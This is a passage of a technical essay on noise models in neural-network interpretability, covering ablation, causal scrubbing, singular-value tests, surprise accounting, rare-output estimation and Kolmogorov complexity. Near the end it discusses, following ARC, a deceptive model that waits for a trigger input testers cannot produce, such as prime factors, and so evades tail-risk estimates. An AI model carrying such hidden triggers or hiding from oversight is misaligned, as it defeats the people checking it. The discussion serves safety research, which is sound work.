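The most direct test of a noise model is ablation, which Gross and colleagues used on their small transformers. Researchers replace the residue with whatever the noise model predicts, and the common forms of ablation differ in what they preserve. Suppose that an unexplained activation is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half:

| Method | Replacement | What it preserves |
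|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | 5 | The average |
| Resampling ablation | 4 or 6, taken from a random other input | The possible values and how often each occurs |

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling all cut the connection between an activation and the current input, while the rest of the explained part computes as normal. Zero ablation also feeds the network a value it never otherwise encounters, so a failure may only show that later layers can't handle zeros. Mean ablation has a milder form of this problem. Resampling avoids it for one activation, but not for several activations taken from different inputs, since their combination may never occur naturally.

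An artificial activation that passes one test of realism may fail another. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built artificial activations from SAE features. When these matched real activations in the number of features and the angles between them, the model's sensitivity to them closely resembled its sensitivity to real ones. But real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have almost no effect on later layers, and the artificial ones did not.

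A team from AI Safety Camp, a research programme, used ablation to test SAE errors in Gemma 2 2B. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, the task is to choose a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls". The team scored the model with a measure called faithfulness:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for the right form of the verb over the wrong one. M is the full model, C is the model after the ablation, and ∅ is the model with every feature and every error set to its average. A score of 1 means the ablation did no harm, and 0 means the ablated model did no better than ∅.

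The team replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages in every layer except the last two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. If the errors had been noise unrelated to the task, faithfulness would have stayed near 1.

Restoring as few as three features from layers 16 to 21 to their original values completely repaired the damage. The errors therefore seem to affect the answer mostly by helping the model compute a few features that the SAEs in later layers do capture. The team's preferred explanation, which they consider speculative, is that the model builds some features gradually over several layers, so the unfinished versions don't match anything in a single layer's dictionary. The errors might instead contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, or older, partly redundant mechanisms left over from earlier in training.

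The team also ran the model on a matching sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number, and copied individual errors from that sentence into the original. This shifted the model's preference towards the other form of the verb, so at least some of the errors carry information about the subject. Removing the errors could not show this on its own, because it might affect the model merely by pushing the activations outside their usual range.

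Once the team restored some later features, the model did better with the errors set to zero than with the errors set to their averages. This was unexpected, because zero ablation should disturb the network more than mean ablation. An ablation score evidently depends on what replaces the errors as well as on the errors themselves.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests what an explanation leaves out. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from an AI safety research organisation, applies the same idea to the explained part as well. An explanation usually claims that each component depends on only a few facts about the input. If so, a tester can swap in the component's activation from any other input that agrees on those facts. The procedure is roughly:

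1. State which components matter to the behaviour, and what each one computes.
2. For every component that supposedly doesn't matter, take its activation from a random other input.
3. For every component that does matter, take its activation from a random input that agrees on whatever the component supposedly computes.
4. Run the network with these activations and compare its average performance with the original.

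If the explanation claims that a component computes only whether the subject is plural, the tester may replace its activation for "The girls" with its activation for "The teachers", but not with its activation for "The teacher". Redwood Research used the method to refine explanations of how a small language model continues patterns from earlier in a text, and how another network checks whether brackets balance.

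Causal scrubbing in effect turns an explanation into a noise model and samples from it. It holds fixed the facts specified in the explanation and breaks every relation that is unimportant according to the explanation. If performance drops, at least one of those relations mattered.

### How a pass can hide errors

If performance doesn't drop, the evidence is weaker. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defines a behaviour as the average of some quantity over a set of inputs, and an average can stay the same while the individual results change.

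Suppose the residue helps a network on half of its inputs, where the loss is 0.5, and hurts it on the other half, where the loss is 1.5, so the average loss is 1. After resampling, each input gets a helpful or a harmful residue at random. The average is still 1, but the loss on half of the inputs has gone up or down by 1. A tester who looked only at the average would miss this change, which would show up if the outputs were compared input by input.

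Errors can also cancel within a single input. Suppose an explanation omits two components, one of which adds an amount r that varies by input while the other subtracts it. The output stays the same if the tester sets both to zero or takes both from the same alternative input. But if the tester takes them from two different inputs, they no longer cancel. If r has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 2. The same residue therefore passes or fails depending on whether the noise model draws its parts together or separately.

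The AI Safety Camp team got a misleading average when they tested a circuit of about 1,000 nodes by averaging out everything else. The circuit's mean faithfulness over 50,538 prompts was 0.833. But when the full model was unsure of the verb, the denominator of the faithfulness formula was close to zero, and the score could fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. When the team kept only the 16,433 prompts on which the model was confident, the mean fell to 0.526. The scores formed two clusters, with few near the mean, because the circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

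Engels and colleagues describe another common score, the percentage of loss recovered, which compares the damage from using an explanation with the damage from removing the activations altogether. This score can make an explanation look better than it is, because removing the activations does so much damage. Suppose a model's loss is 2, rises to 3 when the residue is removed, and rises to 13 when the activations are removed entirely. The explanation recovers 10 of the 11 lost points, or 91%. But an increase of 1 in the usual loss means that the model typically gives the correct token only about 37% of the probability it gave before.

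### Weights that look random

Weights need a different test, because they don't vary with the input. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. If the entries of a large matrix are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, nearly all the singular values fall within a range that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts. For m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, the range is

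σ√n × (1 − √(m/n)) to σ√n × (1 + √(m/n))

If a random matrix has four times as many columns as rows, its singular values range from 0.5 to 1.5 times σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the entries and n is the number of columns. For a square matrix, the range starts at zero. Values well outside the range suggest that training has changed the matrix.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, applied this test to the transformers BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B. The query matrices, which help determine what each token attends to, had many values above the range. Most values in the attention-output matrices, which process the result of attention, fell within it.

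To check that the outliers reflected something learned, Staats and colleagues compared the directions that a matrix stretches with the main directions in which its input activations vary. In one BERT matrix, the directions with singular values outside the range had overlaps above 0.5 with the activation directions. A random direction's largest overlap with any of the 768 activation directions would be about 0.12. Directions with singular values inside the range had much lower overlaps.

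If the random-looking part is noise, removing it should do little harm. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of Pythia's matrices into ten groups by size. They set one group at a time to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text from books. Removing the largest tenth did a lot of damage for every type of matrix. In the up- and down-projection matrices, which widen the activations and then narrow them again, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle.

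This fits the random-matrix test, because these matrices aren't square and some of their smallest singular values had fallen below the random range. Treating small values as noise would have thrown away learned structure. But the test doesn't perfectly predict which singular values can be removed. In the query, key and value matrices, the smaller ones also contributed to performance, even though Pythia's outliers in those matrices were all at the large end.

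Further training also changes which singular values can be removed without harm. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards made it fall sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning stores information in these small values, and suggest, without testing it, that pruning a model after alignment training might therefore undo some of the alignment. Another possible explanation for the difference is that the model can adapt during fine-tuning if the values have already been removed, but has no chance to adapt if they are removed afterwards.

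A more basic limitation of singular values is that they describe one matrix at a time. Suppose one layer is a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix W of independent random numbers with variance 1, and the next layer is its transpose, Wᵀ. Each matrix passes the test, because all of the structure is in the relation between the two layers. The diagonal entries of their product add up to about 1,000,000, whereas for two unrelated random matrices the total would typically be within a thousand or so of zero.

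Staats and colleagues showed something similar in small image classifiers with ten classes. They trained one network normally and another with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of each, until 80% of the total was gone. The normal network still reached 50%, but the frozen one's accuracy fell to chance.

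The frozen weights were completely random, since training never changed them. The network still needed them, because its later layers had learned to work with those particular values.

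## How far off can the surprise estimate be?

The surprise of a behaviour depends on the probability that the noise model gives it, so an error in the noise model makes the surprise wrong by some number of bits. If the probability is too low, the behaviour looks more surprising than it is, and the explainer may search for structure that isn't there. If it is too high, real structure looks like chance. At least four mistakes can cause such errors. The worked numbers below are new calculations, not published results, though one corrects figures that Hilton gave for his circuit.

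### Small correlations in a large sum

Suppose an output is the sum of n unexplained terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair of terms has correlation r. The variance of the sum is

n(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 10,000 independent terms, r is 0 and the standard deviation is 100. If r is 0.001, the variance is about 110,000 and the standard deviation is about 332.

Suppose the sum is 600 or more, and that the terms are jointly Gaussian. Under the presumption of independence, 600 is six standard deviations from the mean, so the probability is about one in a billion and the surprise is 29.9 bits. With the correlation included, 600 is only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the probability is about 0.035 and the surprise is 4.8 bits. The noise model therefore overstates the surprise by about 25 bits.

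A single shared influence could produce these correlations if it accounted for just 0.1% of each term's variance. The shared parts move together, so their sum has a standard deviation of 316. The parts that make up the other 99.9% of the variance mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 100.

Nobody would find this by checking pairs of terms. A correlation estimated from N samples has a typical error of about 1/√N, so with a million samples the error is as large as the correlation. Detecting it clearly in any one pair would take about nine million samples. Measuring the sum directly is far easier, because a variance 11 times larger than expected shows up within a few dozen runs. But the explainer has to know which sum to measure, and a few dozen runs give little information about the shape of the distribution's tails.

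Negative correlations cause the opposite error, because the omitted parts tend to cancel one another. If r is −0.00005, the variance is half of what independence predicts, and a sum of 600 carries 56 bits of surprise instead of 30.

### One circuit, drawn once

The total surprise for Hilton's circuit was still 107.25 bits after the explainer noticed that its final gate was an OR, mostly because the calculation treats the 256 inputs as independent.

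In his reference class, where coin flips decide every gate and every NOT, the full explanation needs 23 independent coincidences, each with probability 1/2. A random circuit satisfies all 23 with probability 2⁻²³. Every circuit that satisfies them always outputs TRUE, so at least one circuit in 2²³ always outputs TRUE. The surprise of this behaviour is therefore at most 23 bits, even for someone who has no explanation.

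If we already know that the final gate is an OR, only 22 coincidences remain, so the behaviour carries at most 22 more bits. Hilton's calculation gave 106.25 bits, at least 84 too many, because it raised the 3/4 chance of TRUE on a single input to the power of 256, as if someone rewired the circuit before each input.

Even 23 bits is far too high, because many circuits that don't fit Hilton's pattern also always output TRUE. This circuit is regular enough for us to calculate the exact probability. Take a pair of corresponding wires, one from each half, and let p be the probability that they are never both FALSE. For wires that come straight from the inputs, p is 1/2, the chance that exactly one of them has a NOT. Two such pairs feed two corresponding gates, and there are three cases:

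- Both gates are ORs (probability 1/4). Their outputs are never both FALSE if at least one of the two pairs of wires is never both FALSE, which has probability 2p − p².
- One gate is an AND and the other an OR (probability 1/2). Both pairs of wires need the property, which has probability p².
- Both gates are ANDs (probability 1/4). Some input always makes both outputs FALSE.

Averaging these cases gives p/2 + p²/4 as the new value of p. The random NOTs on the outputs don't change it, because ANDs and ORs are equally common. Over the three layers, p falls from 0.5 to 0.313, 0.181 and 0.098. The final gate also has to be an OR, which halves the last figure to 0.049.

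So about one circuit in 20 in Hilton's reference class always outputs TRUE. The true surprise is 4.3 bits, compared with the 256 bits he gave for the case with no explanation. Most of the apparent coincidence that suggested a hidden reason came from an error in the noise model.

If surprise accounting used exact probabilities, no explanation could have a lower total than no explanation at all. The total would be the surprise of the explanation's facts and the behaviour both being true, and that can't be more probable than the behaviour alone. Hilton's 23 bits are an improvement only over estimates that were badly wrong. The explanation is still valuable to someone who can't do the exact calculation, and nobody can do it for a large trained network. But when an explanation of such a network removes 84 bits, we can't easily tell how many of those bits came from errors in the original estimate.

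Treating inputs as independent can also understate surprise. For the coin whose bias somebody picked at random, the probability of five heads and five tails in ten flips is about 1/4 if every flip uses a new coin, but only 1/11 if all ten use the same one. Assuming independence therefore understates the surprise of a balanced result, though it overstates the surprise of a uniform run.

The same mistake can happen between layers. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a network whose first layer computes a scrambled yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The second layer computes the function again and outputs 1 if the answers agree, which they always do. An estimator that works one layer at a time and can't predict the function's answers models them as two separate coin flips, so it assigns a probability of 0.5 to an output of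 1. Over 100 inputs, it would count 100 bits of surprise even though the output is certain. ARC concludes that an estimator has to model all the layers together, so that it can treat the answer as one coin flip used twice.

### A noise model that allows almost anything

An explainer could guard against both mistakes by choosing a broader noise model that allows for correlations and unknown biases. But a noise model that is too broad hides structure, because it makes almost any result unsurprising.

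Suppose the unexplained sum has a standard deviation of 100, but a cautious explainer assumes 1,000. A result of 600 or more should carry 29.9 bits of surprise, which would be strong evidence that something had pushed the sum upwards. Under the explainer's assumption, that result has a probability of 0.27 and carries only 1.9 bits, so the surprise estimate is 28 bits too low.

Ordinary results can show that the broad model is wrong. If it were right, about 27% of inputs would give a sum above 600. If the sum stays below 600 on 100 independent inputs, that result has 46 bits of surprise under the broad model and almost none under the correct one. An explainer who scores only the unusual results will miss this evidence.

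This check requires a residue that varies from input to input. If the noise model draws the residue only once, a single network provides one draw, with no ordinary draws to compare it to. For example, if every bias of a coin is equally likely, 1,000 heads in a row carry only 10 bits of surprise. An account of how somebody weighted the coin is then worth including only if it takes fewer than 10 bits, so surprise accounting could reject a correct account that takes 50.

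### Parameters fitted to the data

A natural way to choose the breadth of the noise model is to measure it. But a measured number is part of the explanation, and leaving out its cost makes the total surprise too low. The Bayesian information criterion, which ARC likens to surprise accounting, suggests how much to charge. For k parameters fitted to N observations, the cost is

(k/2) log₂ N

The formula follows from how precisely the data can determine each parameter. With N observations, the uncertainty in a parameter is typically proportional to 1/√N, so recording its value to that precision takes about log₂ √N = ½ log₂ N bits.

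Suppose an explainer models 512 activations as jointly Gaussian and fits the model to 65,536 inputs. The model has 512 means and 131,328 variances and covariances. Each of these parameters adds half of log₂ 65,536, or 8 bits, for a total of about 1.05 million bits.

Extra parameters always seem to help if the total leaves out the bits needed to specify them. Fitting a parameter to pure noise lowers the surprise of the same data by about 0.7 bits on average, so 131,840 useless parameters would appear to explain about 95,000 bits. When the total includes the bits needed to specify them, these parameters make it far worse.

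The formula is an approximation for large samples, and it assumes that nobody had a reason to expect particular parameter values. The estimate doesn't need to count parameters calculated from the weights. Cumulant propagation, for instance, derives its means and covariances from the weights, which the explainer already has.

### Why rare events suffer most

A small error in the noise model can have little effect on the estimated probability of ordinary results and a large effect on that of rare ones. Suppose Gaussian noise has a standard deviation 5% larger than the explainer thinks. A result at least two of the explainer's standard deviations above the mean is then 1.25 times as likely as she calculates. At six standard deviations the factor is 5.6, and at ten it is about 110.

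Multiplying many small probabilities makes the problem worse. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical detector that labels an action catastrophic if it is too large in 20 directions at once. If a different feature of the network is responsible for each direction, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, treating the features as independent gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, or 133 bits of surprise, that all 20 are active.

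But suppose we change ARC's example so that a shared cause activates all 20 features on one input in a million. The true probability is then at least 10⁻⁶, which is 10³⁴ times higher than if the features were independent. Each feature's frequency rises only from 1% to 1.0001%, and the correlation between any two features is about 0.0001. A noise model could match every frequency and correlation to three decimal places and still miss the shared cause, which accounts for almost all of the probability that the 20 features activate together.

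Ordinary data is also a poor guide to which features the noise model needs. ARC points out that a sparse autoencoder's training data probably won't contain any catastrophic inputs, so it may not learn the features that would identify them. ARC sketches a version that calculates its training loss from a distribution that includes such inputs. But this loss is still an average, so a "lethality" feature that is useless on typical inputs would barely improve it. ARC leaves open what loss would be better.

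### A test on small language models

Gabriel Wu, who also estimated the small transformer's accuracy for ARC, worked with Hilton on the most direct test of a noise model on rare outputs, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers. They fed each one random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as English words, Spanish text and Python code, choosing each token independently. The task was to estimate how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular token, such as "tree".

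The test used tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Running about 4.3 billion inputs from each source through each model gave the true probabilities. The estimation methods were limited to roughly 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have estimated zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an output occurs only when two positions each contain a particular token. Each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the output's probability is one in a million. If we raise both chances to one half, we see the output in a quarter of runs. We count each occurrence as (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million, so the average is still one in a million. One method changes the probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, which lets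 it find combinations of tokens that together produce the output. Like ordinary sampling, neither method needs a noise model.

The other two methods extrapolate from a fitted distribution. The simpler one measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score, treats this gap as Gaussian and calculates how often the target should have the highest score.

The more elaborate one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the presumption of independence:

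1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the 512 activations just before the final step, which turns them into a score for every token.
2. Rescale the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
3. Find the direction in which the smallest change from the average activation would produce the target token.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part along this direction and a remainder.
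5. Combine every part with every remainder, as if the two were independent, and report the share of combinations that produce the target.

This gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. If the two parts are independent and contribute equally to a one-in-a-billion event, about 32,000 samples are enough to find it. If one part alone determines the outcome, recombining them doesn't help, and QLD needs about a billion samples, as ordinary sampling does.

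Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with a loss that depends on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. These are the averages over the eight sources:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
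| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The Gaussian fit was hardly better than giving every token the same probability. QLD was clearly better than that but worse than both importance sampling methods. Its advantage over a constant guess shrank in the deeper models.

### Where the extrapolation failed

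Hilton (2025) said in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, that QLD grew out of an attempt to model the scores as Gaussian. The Gaussian described the bulk of the distribution but not the tails, where the rare outputs are. Splitting the activations in two turned out to be the useful part.

QLD drops the Gaussian assumption but still assumes the two parts are independent. Step 2 guarantees only the weaker condition that they are uncorrelated. Suppose one part is +10 or −10, equally often, on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest, and the other part behaves the same way on a different 1%. Their correlation is zero, but they never both equal 10. Recombining them as if they were independent would make both equal 10 on 1 in 40,000 inputs.

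More samples would fix the errors that come from an unequal split between the two parts, but not those that come from dependence. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its loss improved and then levelled off, but remained worse than importance sampling's. They attribute this to a poor independence assumption.

The results also varied a lot by source. On the four-layer model, QLD did fairly well with English words, with a loss of 1.57. Another source paired letters with words, as in "A for American R for Return", and ended with a random letter. There, QLD's loss was 2.39, almost the same as the 2.50 for a constant guess, while the random walk's was 0.55. In such prompts, the right continuation can depend on how distant tokens are related.

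The test may also overstate the methods' accuracy. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula whose constants they fitted to the true probabilities, which someone estimating an unknown risk would not have. They made this adjustment partly because an estimate of zero would have had an infinite loss. They scored each token using constants fitted to the other tokens, which guards against overfitting.

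Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, raised this objection and repeated the test with a loss that stays finite at zero. They found that QLD tends to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. With the correlated sum, by contrast, assuming independence made the rare event look too unlikely. So we can't correct for the presumption of independence by assuming real risks are always higher than the estimate.

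They also tried a noise model that gives each direction a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Their method reaches a rare event in stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion might take nine stages, with a tenth of the activations passing each one. At each stage, the method discards the activations furthest from producing the target, copies the rest and moves the copies at random in a way consistent with the noise model. When they tuned the method, Gaussian versions typically had about five times the loss of the heavy-tailed ones.

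The new method was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. It still treats the rescaled directions as independent, and some of its worst underestimates came from tails that didn't match the real ones. It can also arrive at activations that no actual input produces. The new method did better under losses that penalise overestimates and underestimates about equally, except for a near tie on the two-layer model under one of those losses. QLD tends to overestimate, so it did better under losses that penalise underestimates heavily.

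### Other recent approaches

Most other recent work runs the whole network instead of modelling the residue. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate how often a model's random choices lead to a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method shifts the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then uses importance sampling to correct for the shift. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) does something similar by changing the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more computation to partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the event. It describes the field as still at an early stage.

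These methods have to produce examples of the rare event, which can be impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives one particular 256-bit output, but treating the output as random immediately gives a sensible probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

Jones and colleagues estimated the risk separately for many prompts, then used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the worst risks among the far larger number of prompts that a deployed model would receive. The forecast still depends on the tail of the risk distribution continuing the pattern seen in the measured prompts.

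### Probabilities smaller than the error

Even the true probabilities in Wu and Hilton's test are uncertain at the lower end. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found this error small compared with the errors of the methods.

A probability can also be smaller than the error of the method that estimates it. Suppose an estimator is typically off by one in a trillion, and a model misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. On any input distribution that a tester could write down without knowing the factors, the chance of drawing such an input is so small that the estimate would look the same as for a harmless model. Training the model to lower the estimate wouldn't help either, because the estimator's errors would be larger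 than any reduction in the true probability.

ARC replies that the estimates don't have to be accurate, only good enough to distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one. A model that is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, so it should act catastrophically far more often than a benign model would by accident. This requires a distribution of test inputs on which such mistakes happen often enough to detect. ARC accepts that if the model is waiting for an input that the testers can't produce, they may not be able to tell whether it would behave catastrophically.

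Hilton suggests that testers might describe a distribution without being able to sample from it, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. The trigger could then be common within the distribution, so the estimator wouldn't have to estimate a tiny probability. But it would have to work out how the model behaves on inputs nobody has seen, whereas QLD starts from 65,536 samples.

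## Is "explaining noise" well defined?

All of these errors come from putting the wrong distribution in place of the residue. It might seem better to explain the residue itself, but that request can mean at least three things. Suppose an explanation leaves out a weight of 0.0137. Someone might want to know:

- why the weight is exactly 0.0137
- why the explanation can leave it out
- how it came to be 0.0137

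In principle, we can explain how the weight came to be 0.0137. A random number generator produced its starting value, and training then changed it step by step. Anyone who has the training code, the data and the generator's seed, and who does the arithmetic in the same order, will get 0.0137 again. But we can explain every other weight in the same way, including the weights the network needs to perform its task, so a weight's history doesn't tell us whether it is noise.

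Whether the explanation can leave out the weight depends on the behaviour we want to explain, as it did for the top half of Hilton's circuit. De Morgan's law gives a complete answer there, with no need to specify the gates in the top half. For most networks, the best available answer is an estimate of how much the behaviour would change if the weight took another value from the noise model.

The exact value is harder to explain. There may be a rule behind it, or there may be nothing to say except that it is 0.0137. Algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, makes this question precise for long lists of such values.

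### Strings with no shorter description

*Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2019) compares two results of 30 coin flips. One is an irregular mixture of 0s and 1s, and the other is 30 zeros. Each has a probability of 2⁻³⁰. But "Print thirty zeros" describes the zeros in 18 characters, while the only obvious way to describe the irregular string is to write it out.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string is random in this sense if its shortest program is at least as long as the string. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant can be much larger than a 30-bit string or the 45 binary choices in Hilton's circuit, but it makes little difference for a million weights.

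Nearly all strings are random or close to it, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself. The request to explain exact values therefore has a definite answer, which is the shortest program that prints them. If that program is no shorter than the list of values, there is no rule to find.

To call a residue noise, we also need to specify the kind of noise. If P is the noise model, the randomness deficiency of x is

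d(x | P) = log₂(1/P(x)) − K(x | P)

where K(x | P) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given P. The first term is the surprise of x under the noise model. The deficiency is the number of those bits that a better description could save.

If we treat the 256 outputs of Hilton's circuit as coin flips, every possible list of outputs carries 256 bits of surprise, so surprise alone can't distinguish 256 TRUEs from a typical list of coin flips. The deficiency can, because it is most of those 256 bits for the TRUEs, which a very short program prints, and about zero for the typical list.

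Maguire and colleagues argue that people respond to deficiency as well as improbability. In 2009, the same six numbers came up in two consecutive draws of the Bulgarian national lottery. The authorities set up a commission to investigate, even though any other six numbers would have been just as unlikely.

### Splitting off the regular part

Most objects are partly regular, and a two-part code describes them in two steps. It first describes a set S that contains x, then gives the position of x in a list of the set's members:

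length = K(S) + log₂ |S|

where |S| is the number of members. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, give the example of a series of astronomical observations. The laws of gravity go in the first part, and the particular measured parameters go in the second.

If x is a string of 1,000 coin flips followed by 1,000 zeros, S can be the set of all 2,000-bit strings that end in 1,000 zeros. Describing S takes only a few bits, and specifying x's position in S takes 1,000 bits. If the two lengths add up to about K(x), then S has captured everything regular about x. The simplest such set is the regular part of x, and x's position in that set is the noise.

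We can also use the split to show that the noise doesn't matter. Vereshchagin and Vitányi imagine sending a picture of rain through a channel too narrow for the full image. The sender can transmit that it is rain, and the receiver can draw the drops at random, because any typical arrangement will do. More generally, an object with low deficiency has every simple property that nearly all members of S have.

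For example, suppose an estimate of a network's accuracy is wrong for one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the residues in S, and it takes 200 bits to specify which ones. Then the estimate is right for every residue whose deficiency is below about 800 bits. So the estimate can still be right after some selection by training, because k bits of optimization hardly ever produce a deficiency much above k bits.

However, the split isn't always unique. Given a string of 1,000 coin flips, we could choose the set of all strings with the same first half, or the set of all strings with the same second half. Each set takes about 500 bits to describe and leaves 500 bits of noise, but a different half of the string is noise in each case. We can avoid this by choosing the simplest set, which contains all strings of 1,000 flips, so that every flip counts as noise.

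The simplest set can also be useless because the theory allows any set that a program can list, including some very odd ones. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, consider an old recording covered in dust and scratches. They show that, for this reason, the theory doesn't deliver the split we might hope for, with the original sound as the regular part and the scratches as the noise.

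We can run every program of up to m bits at once, list the outputs as the programs finish, and cut the list into blocks. For a suitable m, the block that contains x is about as good a model of x as any other. But the information in the block is mostly about how long the list is, and therefore about which programs ever stop. It has little to do with x, so two unrelated recordings could have the same "regular part".

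Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, argues that the regular part is also tiny for almost any string found in the physical world. If the shortest program for a string has a million bits, the regular part takes about 20 bits, ignoring constants, and nearly all the rest is noise. Ordinary computation can't turn ordinary data into an exception, so unless the training data were already exceptional, a trained network would count as almost entirely noise, including whatever makes it work.

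Epstein concludes that the split needs substantial limits on which models we allow and how we encode them. Without limits, the models fit nearly every string equally well, so no data could count against them. A narrower family, such as models in which each bit depends only on the previous few, can fit badly, so a good fit is informative. Vereshchagin and Shen describe another limit, allowing a set only if a short program that always stops can find it from x.

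Researchers who model the residue as Gaussian or independent choose a narrow family of noise distributions. This choice makes the division into structure and noise well defined, but only relative to that family.

### Easy to refute, impossible to prove

One program that is shorter than the residue and prints it is enough to refute the claim that the residue is noise. If such a program exists, running all the shorter programs in parallel will eventually find it. Otherwise the search never ends, because some of the programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

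A mathematical proof can't close this gap. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that for any formal system of mathematics there is a limit, L, such that nobody can use the system to prove that K(x) is greater than L for any particular string x. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that such proofs did exist for some very large L.
2. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that some string x has K(x) > L, and print that x.
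3. The program only has to contain the rules of the system and the number L, which takes about log₂ L bits to write down. When L is large, the program is much shorter than L bits.
4. So a program shorter than L bits prints x, which contradicts the proof.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. A network with a million 16-bit weights contains 16 million bits. Nearly all strings of that length are random, but nobody can prove that a particular one is random.

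We can still have good reason to believe that a string is noise. If coin flips produced the string, the chance that its randomness deficiency is 20 bits or more is less than one in a million. But that confidence comes from knowing the source, not from examining the string. So even when "noise" has an exact definition, new evidence could overturn the claim that a string is noise.

An explainer also cannot measure how much she has missed. She can tell when an explanation has improved, because a search can keep finding shorter two-part codes. But Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no computation can steadily approach, from above or from below, a measure of how well the best model of a given complexity fits. ARC's rule for when to stop looking avoids this problem by using outside information, the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour.

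### Noise as what no practical test can detect

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, but cryptographers define randomness with a time limit. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a much longer string. The output counts as random if no polynomial-time test (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length) can distinguish it from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing.

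Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, but they do if one-way functions exist, as cryptographers generally assume. So under this definition too, a claim that something is noise could be overturned if someone finds a better test.

The definition of pseudorandomness applies to a generator with a random seed, not to a single string. A fast test can recognise any fixed string by comparing its input with a stored copy, so we can call a string pseudorandom only by treating it as one of the many strings the generator could have produced.

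### A hash function

The two definitions classify the output of a cryptographic hash function differently. Suppose someone applies SHA-256 to each number from 1 to a million and joins the outputs into one string of 256 million bits. A program of a few kilobytes can print the whole string, so its deficiency is nearly 256 million bits. But someone who found the string without knowing its origin would have no known practical way to tell it from coin flips. Whether the string is noise to her depends on what she knows, because if she guessed the origin, she could confirm the guess immediately by hashing the number 1.

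Suppose a network computes SHA-256 and we want to explain its outputs. The three requests have different answers. We can derive the exact output for a given input by running the hash, and nobody knows a much quicker way. If we only want to know how often the first output bit is 1, we can ignore the details of the hash and treat the outputs as random, which gives one half. The outputs look random because cryptographers designed the function that way. There is a separate dispute about whether running the hash explains an output or only computes it.

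### Weights that come from a seed

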